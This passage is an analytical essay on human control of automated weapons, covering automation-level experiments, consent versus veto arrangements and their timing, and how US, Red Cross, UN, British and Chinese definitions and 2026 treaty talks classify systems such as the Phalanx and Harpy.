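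The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks because it averages the results of only two of the six studies, the ones that measured what happened when people had to take the task back. Rovira and colleagues and Crocoll and Coury instead tested whether people notice bad advice from an aid that is still running. Both kinds of failure can happen in a weapon, but they call for different skills. A Patriot crew might have to spot one misclassified track among many correct ones. If the computer on a Phalanx fails during a missile attack, nobody on the ship could take over its work by hand, however well they understood the situation.

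Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people operate nuclear power plants, agree with the engineer David Kaber that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They want researchers to study the problems that designers of real systems face instead of artificial tasks. In their later experiment, licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator did not show the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. An experienced air defence crew is probably more like those operators than like students who have practised a task for an hour, so the size of the effect in a real battery is uncertain.

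### Is it safer to automate analysis?

The experiments favour giving people information over giving them recommendations, at least when the aid is fairly reliable and there is time to think. None of the 18 experiments tested whether a machine can safely take over all the analysis as long as a person makes the decision. Onnasch and colleagues note that none compared a high level of automation in an early function with a low level in a later one, and that their method could not have ranked the two. The experiments therefore don't show whether a machine that does all the identification and none of the deciding is safer than one that offers a rough suggestion based on a person's own identification.

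Automation of the early functions can mislead people. In one experiment, people searched for a target while wearing a head-mounted display that gave cues. For one group, the cue was wrong on 17 per cent of trials. An arrow or a small map showing the target's location helped more than a picture of the target. But when the cues were wrong, people followed the location cues more blindly than the picture, even though these cues only showed them where to look and didn't recommend a decision.

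People can also make too little use of good analysis. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) covers tasks in which a person and an aid both judge whether a signal is present. People made nearly the best possible use of an aid that was little better than chance, but they used a highly reliable one far less efficiently. Leaving the final judgment to a person can therefore reduce accuracy even when the machine is right.

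Errors in one function can also affect the next. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (Hora de Carvalho, 2024) discusses the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which a faulty sensor misread the aircraft's angle and software responded by pushing the nose down. The fault began in information acquisition and caused harm through action implementation, a connection that a designer could easily miss when setting the four levels one at a time.

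### When a label settles the decision

A more basic objection is that analysis and decision may not be separate. Suppose a crew's orders are to engage any hostile aircraft within 40 kilometres. Software labels an aircraft "hostile" at 30 kilometres, and an officer has to decide whether to fire. Because the orders already specify what to do about a hostile aircraft, the officer can hold fire only by doubting the label, which takes time and some independent knowledge of the aircraft. Yet on the profile, automation is high for analysis and low for decision selection, which appears to match the arrangement that Parasuraman and colleagues recommend.

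The experiments offer little reassurance about such labels. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo argue that information aids succeed because they leave the raw data in view and do not recommend a course of action. A "hostile" label on a radar screen can replace the speed, height and radio signals behind it with one word, and under those orders the word amounts to an instruction to fire. Crocoll and Coury treated a recommended identification as decision automation, so the same output could be classed as analysis in one profile and as decision selection in another.

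Defenders of the model can reasonably answer that a profile at least shows that a machine has taken over the analysis, so a reviewer knows to ask what the officer can still judge. A designer can also treat a label as a decision if the crew's orders allow only one response to it, and apply the stricter advice for lethal decisions. Under such orders, "hostile" would count as a decision, but "unknown, approaching fast" would not, because it leaves several actions open.

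The designer could instead automate less of the analysis. The screen might show that the aircraft is descending, has not answered the identification query and is 5 kilometres outside an airline route. An officer who sees this can consider whether it is an airliner with a broken transponder, a possibility that the label "hostile" rules out. Interpreting the data takes the officer longer, and people can misread correct data, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did.

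Showing the data alongside the label may not stop an officer from accepting a wrong label. In an experiment on aids that gave more or less insight into their advice, more insight made people faster and more accurate overall, but it did not stop them from accepting wrong advice from a highly reliable aid. A navy or air force can measure this for its own crews by putting some false "hostile" labels into simulator exercises and counting how often the officer fires.

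## Asking permission or allowing a veto

A false "hostile" label does harm only if it leads to a shot. Engineers call it management by consent when the weapon fires only after an operator presses a button, and management by exception when it fires at the end of a countdown unless someone stops it.

Under management by consent (level 5 on the ten-level scale), the machine proposes an action and waits for the operator to approve it. Under management by exception (level 6), the machine announces an action and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time. The machine picks the action in both cases, so neither term fits a Predator crew that finds its own target. The Phalanx arguably uses consent in its manual mode. In automatic mode, it uses exception only when the operator has time to stop an engagement before the gun fires its first round. Some weapons let a crew switch between consent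 and exception during a mission.

### What silence means

If the operator does nothing, the attack does not happen under consent but goes ahead under exception. Silence can mean that the operator agrees, but it can also mean that the operator has not seen the notice, is still reading it, is busy with another weapon or has lost the radio link. The machine cannot easily distinguish these cases.

Suppose a drone announces a target and its link to the operator fails ten seconds later. If the drone needs the operator's consent to fire, it keeps circling and the target may escape. If the operator has only a veto, the drone fires when the countdown ends, even though nobody can stop it any more. A designer could make the countdown stop whenever the link fails, but an operator looking at the wrong screen may also miss the chance to veto, and that is harder for the machine to detect.

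The case for an exception to requiring approval before firing is strongest in close-in defence, where a ship can sink because approval came too late. Delay matters less when a drone is attacking a parked truck, because the drone can often come back if it misses.

Even a defensive weapon can kill the wrong people if its operator fails to veto an attack. Mitchell and colleagues place the Patriot's highly automated modes at level 6. They cite the war with Iraq, in which Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. In their account, the operators did not recognise that the system had locked on to aircraft instead of missiles.

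The two arrangements also produce different human errors. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a US Air Force review, reports that pilots take fewer wrong actions as automation takes over direct control, but more often fail to step in when they should. Under exception, a wrongful attack needs no action from the operator, so an investigator who looks for the human decision behind it may find only that nobody vetoed it.

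### The 2005 MIT experiment

Mitchell and colleagues tested a veto at MIT with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated armed drones in an attack on enemy air defences. Nine were serving or trainee officers and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated a military drone. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person did two half-hour sessions, each with 19 targets. The lighter session had seven unexpected events, such as a new threat, a changed order or a drone failure, and the heavier one had 13.

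Three people worked at each of four levels:

- At level 1, the computer showed the attack schedule as a table.
- At level 2, it showed the schedule as a coloured timeline.
- At level 4, it also marked times when several drones would need attention at once, and suggested which attack to delay.
- At level 6, it showed the timeline without these suggestions, and armed and fired the weapons by itself. Up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing, a box with a countdown let the operator cancel the action.

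Operators at levels 1, 2 and 4 armed and fired every weapon by hand. Those three levels therefore describe how much help operators had with the schedule, while level 6 describes who fired. A scale that rated only the decision to fire would put all three groups near the bottom.

At level 6, the drones spent the least time waiting for the operator's attention, and the operators best understood the current situation, though they were no better at predicting what would happen next. Mitchell and colleagues also scored each session on targets destroyed and other objectives met. In the heavier session, level 6 scored significantly higher than level 4, but not significantly higher than levels 1 and 2. In the lighter session, the scores did not differ significantly.

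The score is a poor guide to safety, because an operator who destroyed a wrong target lost 45 points and could earn them back by hitting one average target. A real commander would surely set the penalty far higher.

The wrongful attacks happened when operators missed a change of orders or reacted to it too slowly. During each session, messages with a sound alert removed certain targets from the list, but operators could still destroy them. Mitchell and colleagues counted eight of these errors, one in the lighter session and seven in the heavier one. The difference between the sessions was statistically significant, but the difference between the levels of automation was not (p = 0.878). If the level had no effect, differences at least this large would still occur about 88 per cent of the time, though Mitchell and colleagues write in their summary that level 6 had more of these errors.

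The summary also omits that the level 1 operators, who fired every weapon by hand, destroyed the largest number of wrong targets. Levels 2 and 4 tied for the fewest. Mitchell and colleagues thought level 2 offered the best balance, because its users performed at least moderately well on every measure and had some of the lowest workloads.

These errors do not show whether a veto is more dangerous than firing by hand or equally safe. Each person had nominally five chances to attack a cancelled target, or about 60 chances in the whole experiment and 15 at each level. Eight errors in 60 chances is a rate of 13 per cent. If the chances were independent, a group with that error rate would make no mistakes in 15 chances about 12 per cent of the time, so even a perfect record at one level would have been weak evidence.

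In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a later paper on the same experiment, Cummings and Mitchell suggest that the level 6 operators showed automation bias, leaving the firing to the computer without checking it against the latest orders. They doubt that management by exception suits the release of weapons and think it may fit reconnaissance better. Their caution is sensible, but the eight errors do little to support it. Operators fired by hand at levels 1, 2 and 4. Those at levels 2 and 4 destroyed fewer wrong targets than those at level 6, but those at level 1 did no better. The earlier report attributes the level 1 errors to a heavy workload, a fixed routine of scanning the screens, and cancellations that usually came shortly before the attack. Both explanations are plausible, but three people per level are too few to test either.

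Operators at level 6 correctly cancelled an arming or firing 13 times, but used the countdown box for only five of these. The other eight times they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that the operators understood the situation and were not just reacting to a box. It also suggests that designers could let operators remove a target as soon as the orders change, so that they do not have to rely on the last 30 seconds.

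### Direct comparisons of consent and exception

The MIT experiment did not test management by consent, because Mitchell and colleagues left out level 5, which they considered similar to levels 4 and 6. Cummings and Mitchell nevertheless treat level 4 as the closest equivalent to management by consent, and note that it performed worst. But the level 4 computer never asked for permission to fire. It highlighted future clashes in the schedule, and operators spent too much time asking commanders to delay attacks, often so late that approval was unlikely. The poor result is evidence against a distracting scheduling aid and has little bearing on approval before firing.

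Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared the two arrangements directly in 2002, with people who supervised one, two or four simulated drones. According to a summary by Mitchell and colleagues, management by consent had significant advantages over manual control and management by exception, with the best performance and situation awareness, although people did not always rate their workload as lower. Under manual control, performance fell sharply as the number of drones rose.

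In 2004, Ruff and other colleagues did not find the same advantage for consent over exception. With two or four drones, the two did not differ significantly in performance or workload. In a follow-up with four drones, they varied how long people had to override the computer. Performance was again the same under consent and exception, but shorter time limits under exception raised workload and worsened performance.

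When the computer announced an action under exception, the 2004 participants consistently carried it out themselves instead of letting the countdown finish as the designers intended. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that the participants either did not evaluate the recommendations properly or did not trust the computer. Some may have just wanted to clear the notice from the screen. People who press "go" during a countdown are using exception much like consent, so the lack of a difference between the two is weak evidence about operators who let the countdown finish.

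Cummings and Mitchell also point out that Ruff and colleagues gave each drone a single level of automation in both studies, so it is hard to tell whether the benefit of consent in 2002 came from steering, navigation or managing the payload. For weapon designers, the finding about time limits is probably the most useful, because management by exception requires someone to decide how long the operator has to veto an action.

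### How a veto window runs out

Thirty seconds may be enough time for an operator to respond to one notice, but not to three at once. If three drones give notice of attacks at the same time and the operator needs 12 seconds to review each target, reviewing all three takes 36 seconds. The drones will fire after 30 seconds, before the operator has finished reviewing the third target.

| Notice | Review starts | Review ends | Weapon fires | Time to spare |
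|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 s | 12 s | 30 s | 18 s |
| Second | 12 s | 24 s | 30 s | 6 s |
| Third | 24 s | 36 s | 30 s | −6 s |

The third drone fires when the operator is halfway through reviewing its target. Each of the three drones allowed 30 seconds for a veto, but the operator had only six seconds to look at the evidence for the third target.

If *n* notices arrive together and each review takes *r* seconds, the last review ends after *n* × *r* seconds. The veto window must cover that time plus the time a veto takes to reach the weapon. With 12-second reviews, a 30-second window is enough for two notices, but three need more than 36 seconds.

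Spreading the notices out helps, but it can also hide the problem. If a new notice arrives every 10 seconds, the operator falls two seconds further behind with each one. The operator finishes the first nine reviews in time, but finishes the tenth just as its weapon fires, two minutes after the first notice. From the eleventh on, weapons fire before the operator has finished. A one-minute demonstration would end before these failures began.

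These calculations also assume that the operator starts reviewing the first notice immediately. If the operator first spends 19 seconds on something else, the review of even a single notice will end at 31 seconds, after the deadline. In the MIT experiment, operators' failure to notice that a drone needed attention accounted for 63 per cent of the drones' waiting time in the lighter session and 72 per cent in the heavier one. Queues, in which a drone waited while the operator dealt with another, caused 5 and 11 per cent. A designer who allows for queues but not for inattention will probably make the window too short. The same delays also limit how many drones one person can supervise.

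The operator could veto the third attack without reviewing it. Management by exception would then work like management by consent, provided that the operator watches every countdown and is willing to give up an attack that may be justified. On a ship under fire, a veto without review could let a missile through. The designer could also delay the second and third notices until the operator is free, but this works only if those attacks can be delayed.

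If the system needed the operator's consent, the third drone would still be waiting when the review ended at 36 seconds, and the operator could then approve or refuse. Waiting for consent causes a delay and sometimes means losing the target. In the MIT simulation, each target had a firing window of 20 seconds, so a slow approval could easily have come too late.

Olson describes a "double bind" in which operators are responsible for a system but lack the authority to control it fully. An operator who is responsible for all three attacks but had time to judge only two is in much the same position.

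### When approval becomes a reflex

Management by consent guarantees that a person approves each attack beforehand, but not that the person has checked the target. Suppose a proper review takes 12 seconds per target, and a commander wants decisions on 20 proposed targets within two minutes. The operator then has only six seconds for each. If the operator approves them all, the log will contain 20 human approvals, and the system will have met the definition of management by consent in each case.

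According to research that Olson reviews, people under time pressure use less of the available information or treat it more superficially, rely more on the sources they consider most important, and tend to stick to one strategy. A hurried operator might therefore look at the computer's recommendation but not the video.

A flight simulator experiment tested management by consent with 30 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents, during which air traffic control gave instructions that contained a conflict or that the automation would carry out wrongly. The pilots often missed the problem and so did not stop the automation, especially when short of time. They were most likely to miss a problem when the automation did more than they expected.

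Olson notes that when a pilot enters a different landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions for the descent, and pilots often do not notice. A weapon could cause the same kind of misunderstanding if an operator approved an attack on a vehicle without realising that the software would also fire a second missile if the first one missed. An approval screen can prevent this by listing everything the machine will do once the operator approves.

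More time does not help an operator who cannot check the advice. Olson argues that pilots can lose authority to an aid when its reasoning is too complex for them to assess. In one study he cites, pilots often followed risky suggestions from a flight planning aid that had not accounted for where dangerous weather was heading. Similarly, an operator who sees only a target's location and a confidence score could study them for a minute and still have no independent grounds for refusing.

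Refusing can also take more work than approving. In a study of airline cockpits that Olson cites, more than 75 per cent of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. If approving an attack takes one click but refusing it means entering a new target and route, a busy operator has a reason to approve. Designers can avoid this by making refusal a single click too and letting the drone circle until the operator has time to give it a new task.

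Requiring consent and allowing a veto can lead to the same 20 attacks if the operator hurriedly approves each request or doesn't read the notices. The outcomes differ if the operator collapses or the console fails after the twelfth attack. The attacks stop there if each one needs consent, but if the operator can only veto them, the remaining eight go ahead unless the designer has built in another way to halt them.

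## Where doctrine and treaty talks draw the line on autonomous weapons

Under most official definitions, a weapon is autonomous if it can pick a target and attack it without further human action. This puts the dividing line close to the one between weapons that need a person's approval to attack and weapons whose attacks a person can only veto.

A definition of this type sets a threshold that a weapon either meets or does not, whereas the ten-level scale describes a spectrum on which one weapon can be slightly more automated than another. Officials need thresholds because a rule has to either apply to a weapon or not. But a threshold can separate two nearly identical weapons and group together others that have little in common.

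Governments have not agreed on where to set the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on US policy notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems.

### In, on and out of the loop

Many people describe the operator's role in terms of a "loop", the repeated cycle of detecting, deciding and firing. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack until that person selects or approves the target. A person is on the loop if the weapon attacks by itself while the person watches and can stop it. People are out of the loop if the weapon attacks by itself and nobody can intervene.

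An operator is in the loop under management by consent and on the loop under management by exception, but both terms also cover other arrangements. A Predator crew that finds its own target is in the loop, although the machine has proposed nothing. A Phalanx operator is on the loop even if the gun fires without first notifying the operator.

The same weapon can have different labels. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack, which would put the operator "in the loop". A buyer would need to know whether the drone can attack if the operator does nothing.

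The terms are also ambiguous about which decision they describe. The Harpy's crew is in the loop when choosing the search area and radar frequencies, but out of the loop when the weapon dives. When the manufacturer told Saxon that a person always takes part in acquiring the target, it may have meant those earlier choices.

### The American definitions

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced the original 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also lets operators end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

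The directive divides these three categories at a single threshold, which is whether a weapon can choose a target and fire. Operator-supervised weapons are on the autonomous side because they can do this, even though an operator can stop them.

Semi-autonomous weapons may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, choose when to fire and home in on the target. If software labels an aircraft "hostile" and an officer who has no other way to check orders the attack, the weapon is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. This is true even if the officer approves 20 such targets in two minutes.

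The directive also counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group of targets, but not all tanks of a given model. The Harpy is therefore autonomous in its usual role, because its crew specifies a class of radars and the weapon finds one. A homing missile that locks on after launch can still be semi-autonomous if its crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that its seeker will find only the selected targets. A crew that launched a Harpy at one known radar, with no similar radar nearby, could argue that this use was semi-autonomous.

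Just Security describes a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that seem to belong to the original formation. The brigade selected a formation that no longer exists, and the drones would have to identify which tanks had been part of it.

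### What follows from the American definitions

Under the Pentagon's directive, an autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before the armed forces put it into use. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval but still go through testing and legal review. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

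The armed drone that suggests targets to its crew is semi-autonomous, even with better sensors or route planning. If it is reprogrammed to fire after 20 seconds unless the crew objects, it becomes autonomous. Unless an exemption applied, the Pentagon would have to review the modified drone at both stages, however small the software change.

One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles and ships from sudden or massed attacks, if they fire at materiel, not people. The Phalanx qualifies when it defends a ship against missiles. A similar exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations, which could be far from any American base. The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

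The Pentagon's directive does not ban autonomous weapons. When the current version came out, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns about such weapons.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, whether or not the weapon counts as autonomous. It does not define the phrase. According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had left the phrase vague on purpose, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

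The directive's other rules partly clarify what it means by an appropriate level of judgment. Screens must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Weapons must complete an attack within the time and area that commanders intend, or else stop or ask for more input. A reviewer can test for both requirements. It is much harder to say whether six seconds of attention to each target is enough, and the directive sets no minimum.

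The 2023 version dropped the word "human" in places. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 text as referring to targets that "human operators did not intend". The 2023 text refers instead to "commanders or operators". The change doesn't let software act as the operator, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

### Is the 2023 directive still in force?

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion article published the week of the deadline, still treated the new text as unwritten.

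No replacement appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest known version and probably still applies. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without publishing it.

The memorandum places competing demands on the revision. It calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer "unnecessary barriers", but it also requires controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor an AI system and correct it as needed. An AI-guided munition that lost all contact with its crew after launch, as the Harpy does, would have difficulty meeting that requirement. In a letter to the Pentagon, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days left enough time to analyse the risks, including attacks on American troops.

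*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the new definition should cover the software that assigns targets as well as the drone that attacks them. The current wording already does this in part, because a drone does not count as semi-autonomous if software assigns its target and no operator selects it. But the Pentagon might review the drone and the software separately and find neither autonomous, so it would help to say that they form one weapon system.

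### The Red Cross and the UN experts

In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross defines them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, but its sensors trigger the attack when they detect something that matches a general description of a target. The user therefore does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

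This threshold is as low as the American one, and a simple machine can meet it. The Red Cross regards mines as a simple form of autonomous weapon. It proposes banning only autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and those that target people. For the rest, it wants limits on the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which they are used, along with human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off.

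A Phalanx that fires at missiles over the open sea could probably satisfy these limits. A Harpy attacks objects, so the ban on targeting people would not directly apply, but its hours of unsupervised searching would be much harder to reconcile with the other limits.

The UN expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. Its working text from late 2024 defines an autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify and/or select a target, and engage it, without a human user intervening in those tasks. The group was still discussing this definition in 2025. Jurist, a legal news service, cites separate UN guidance with the wording "identify, select and engage".

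The choice between "and" and "or" in the definition could matter. Suppose a crew identifies ten enemy vehicles and a drone selects which to attack. The drone meets the definition if either identifying or selecting is enough, but might fall outside it if the machine must do both. Under the American directive, the drone could still be semi-autonomous if the crew had selected those ten vehicles as a specific group.

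### Britain and China

Britain used a much higher threshold. The Ministry of Defence's 2017 doctrine on uncrewed aircraft reserved the word "autonomous" for a system that could understand a commander's broader intent, perceive its surroundings and choose between courses of action without human oversight. A radar-guided gun cannot understand intent, so it counted only as automated. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that this definition put Britain out of step with other governments.

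Britain later moved away from this definition without adopting a replacement. In a 2022 policy paper, it opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In 2023 another Lords committee asked the government to adopt a working definition, and the government declined. Like the American phrase about human judgment, British policy now sets a flexible standard for human involvement. But it has no formal threshold that an outsider could use to determine which weapons count as autonomous.

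China's 2022 paper to the UN experts separates "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. It lists five features of the unacceptable ones:

- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill indiscriminately, regardless of the conditions or target.
- They learn from their surroundings and develop beyond what people expect.

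Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always stay under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. The paper seems to treat a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all five features, in which case many weapons could fall into neither group. The original Harpy is not acceptable because nobody can recall it, but it also lacks some of the features of an unacceptable weapon, since it attacks only certain radar signals and does not learn.

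### The three weapons under each definition

The table applies the definitions to the Predator, the Phalanx in automatic mode and the original Harpy after launch. The Harpy's classification under the American definition assumes that the crew has not selected a particular radar.

| Definition | Predator | Phalanx | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the operator | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
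| United States, 2023 | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous |
| Red Cross, 2021 | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| UN working text, late 2024 | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| United Kingdom, 2017 | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| United Kingdom, since 2022 | No formal definition | No formal definition | No formal definition |
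| China, 2022 | Not "unacceptable" | Not "unacceptable" | Not "unacceptable" |

The American, Red Cross and UN definitions agree on how to classify each of the three weapons. All three definitions depend on whether a person selects the target, so their sponsors differ mainly on what should happen to a weapon that meets the definition. The United States requires a review, with exemptions, while the Red Cross wants bans and restrictions. None of the three weapons meets the old British definition or the Chinese criteria.

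The American classification of the Phalanx as an operator-supervised weapon is open to some doubt. Such a weapon must let people intervene before it causes unacceptable damage. At its full rate, the Phalanx fires 150 rounds in the two seconds an alert operator might need to react. That may be acceptable over empty sea, but not with a friendly aircraft in the line of fire. If the gun failed this test, it would still be classed as autonomous, but it would lose the supervised label and the exemption from senior review that comes with it.

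### Where to set the threshold

The main argument for a low threshold is that it depends on what people do. An investigator can ask who selected the target without settling whether a computer understands a commander's intent. A low threshold also covers simple weapons such as the Harpy, whose crew may not know which radar it will destroy.

A low threshold for autonomy also covers defensive systems that have been in service for decades, such as automatic air defences. If a treaty banned everything above a low threshold, the countries that own these systems would have to give up weapons that protect their crews, and many would refuse to sign.

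Supporters of a low threshold can answer that a broad definition does not require a broad ban. Both the Red Cross and the Pentagon define autonomous weapons broadly and then treat some of them more strictly than others. This is a good answer, but it moves the dispute to which weapons should be exempt. For example, a government may call a weapon defensive because it protects a drone, even if that drone is flying over another country.

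A high threshold exempts the old defences and focuses on machines that could behave unpredictably, but it can also exempt every existing weapon. A government could support a ban on the weapons China calls "unacceptable" and give up nothing, since a commander has little use for a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills regardless of the target, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. A manufacturer could also keep a weapon out of that category by adding an off switch, even if the operator would rarely have time to use it.

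Technology can also advance enough to meet a high threshold. In 2017, a weapon that understood a commander's intent seemed a distant prospect. CSIS now describes the goal as a drone that receives an objective and works out for itself how to navigate, find the target and strike it. A government that promised never to build such a machine because it seemed impossible might reconsider once engineers can build one.

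Writers easily switch between thresholds for autonomy, as they do with the Russian V2U drone. CSIS calls the V2U "fully autonomous", but also writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy. Just Security reports that the drone can select and attack targets without an operator, which would be enough to meet the American definition. The more demanding description from CSIS would also require the drone to plan its own route and choose how to strike.

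Both kinds of threshold are hard to verify after an attack. A 2021 UN report raised the possibility that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer, STM, disputed. If a drone can attack with or without an operator's approval, its wreckage may not show which mode it was in.

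### The terms of AI suppliers

AI companies have also had to decide what they mean by "fully autonomous weapons". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon adopted a policy in January 2026 requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company in February and March.

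The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that today's most advanced AI is "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. His public statement that February briefly described them as weapons that take people out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets, without the detail of the Pentagon's glossary. This leaves it unclear whether the Phalanx would count, because the gun selects and engages targets by itself while its operator stays on the loop.

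OpenAI took a different approach in its agreement with the Pentagon, tying the limit to the government's own rules. The clause it published in early 2026 barred its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If the Pentagon relaxed Directive 3000.09, the same clause could allow more.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Anthropic's Claude or any other frontier model in autonomous weapons. The June memorandum nevertheless makes it harder for suppliers to enforce limits on how their AI is used. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system the armed forces depend on, and to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate this policy.

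### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Countries had been discussing autonomous weapons under the UN convention for more than a decade by the time of its Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. The United Nations had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. According to Jurist, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

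The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so a few can block a proposal that most of them want. The United States preferred voluntary rules. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty replied that governments had not written the laws of war with automated targeting decisions in mind.

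On 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding. Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay in banning autonomous weapons that target people.

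The experts will draft the provisions before they recommend whether to make them binding. This order may help them agree on a low threshold, because a government risks less by accepting a broad definition in a voluntary framework. If the text is to become law, that government may later try to narrow the definition, and under the consensus rule it could withhold its agreement until the others accept the change.

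## Graded scales of human control proposed for regulators

The UN experts will begin their work in 2027 with a text that calls for human judgement and control but does not define levels of either. Several academics had already proposed such levels, starting from "meaningful human control", a phrase that British campaigners brought into the debate in 2013. Its supporters still disagree about what it requires.

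Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, base the demand for such control on two premises. One is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The other is that a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, does not really control the attack. If control depends on understanding, an operator can have more or less control, and a regulator can ask how much is enough.

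### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. In *Staying in the loop* (2016), he proposed describing weapons by their level of supervisory control, rather than as autonomous or semi-autonomous, to make it clearer who commands an attack and who is responsible for it. The committee submitted a short version, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, to the UN experts in 2018. In it, Sharkey gives a verdict on each level.

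| Level | What the person and the software do | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person deliberates |
| 3 | Software picks a target and a person must approve the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software picks a target and a person has limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
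| 5 | Software picks a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

Sharkey's level 3 is management by consent, and level 4 is management by exception with a short veto window. Level 5 covers levels 7 and above on the 1978 scale. Sharkey's scale is based only on what the person does, so better sensors or route planning do not change a weapon's level.

He bases his verdicts on psychology's distinction between automatic and deliberate reasoning. Automatic reasoning is fast and suits routine tasks such as riding a bicycle. Deliberate reasoning is slow and needs attention and memory, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it. People reason automatically first and can then correct themselves if they have time.

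Sharkey describes four ways in which automatic reasoning can mislead someone judging a target. People settle on one interpretation and stop doubting it. They invent causes and intentions, so an operator who sees farm workers loading rakes onto a truck may believe they are loading rifles. They readily accept suggestions, including a computer's. They also overlook missing evidence. For example, a man firing a rifle may look like an enemy until the operator notices the wolf hunting his goats.

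At level 1, the operator knows the target area well at the time of the attack, can notice changes since the planning stage, and has time to consider whether the attack is necessary and whom else it might harm. The operator is actively and mentally engaged in the attack and can quickly call it off. Sharkey considers all of these necessary for meaningful control.

Level 2 can meet them, but a hurried or distracted operator may miss a reason to reject a target, and a ranked list encourages the operator to accept the top one. Sharkey argues against level 3 by citing an experiment by Cummings on an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. People who approved or refused the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. Level 4 adds time pressure, and Sharkey thinks it also undermines the presumptions in the laws of war that protect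 civilians, because the attack goes ahead unless someone objects.

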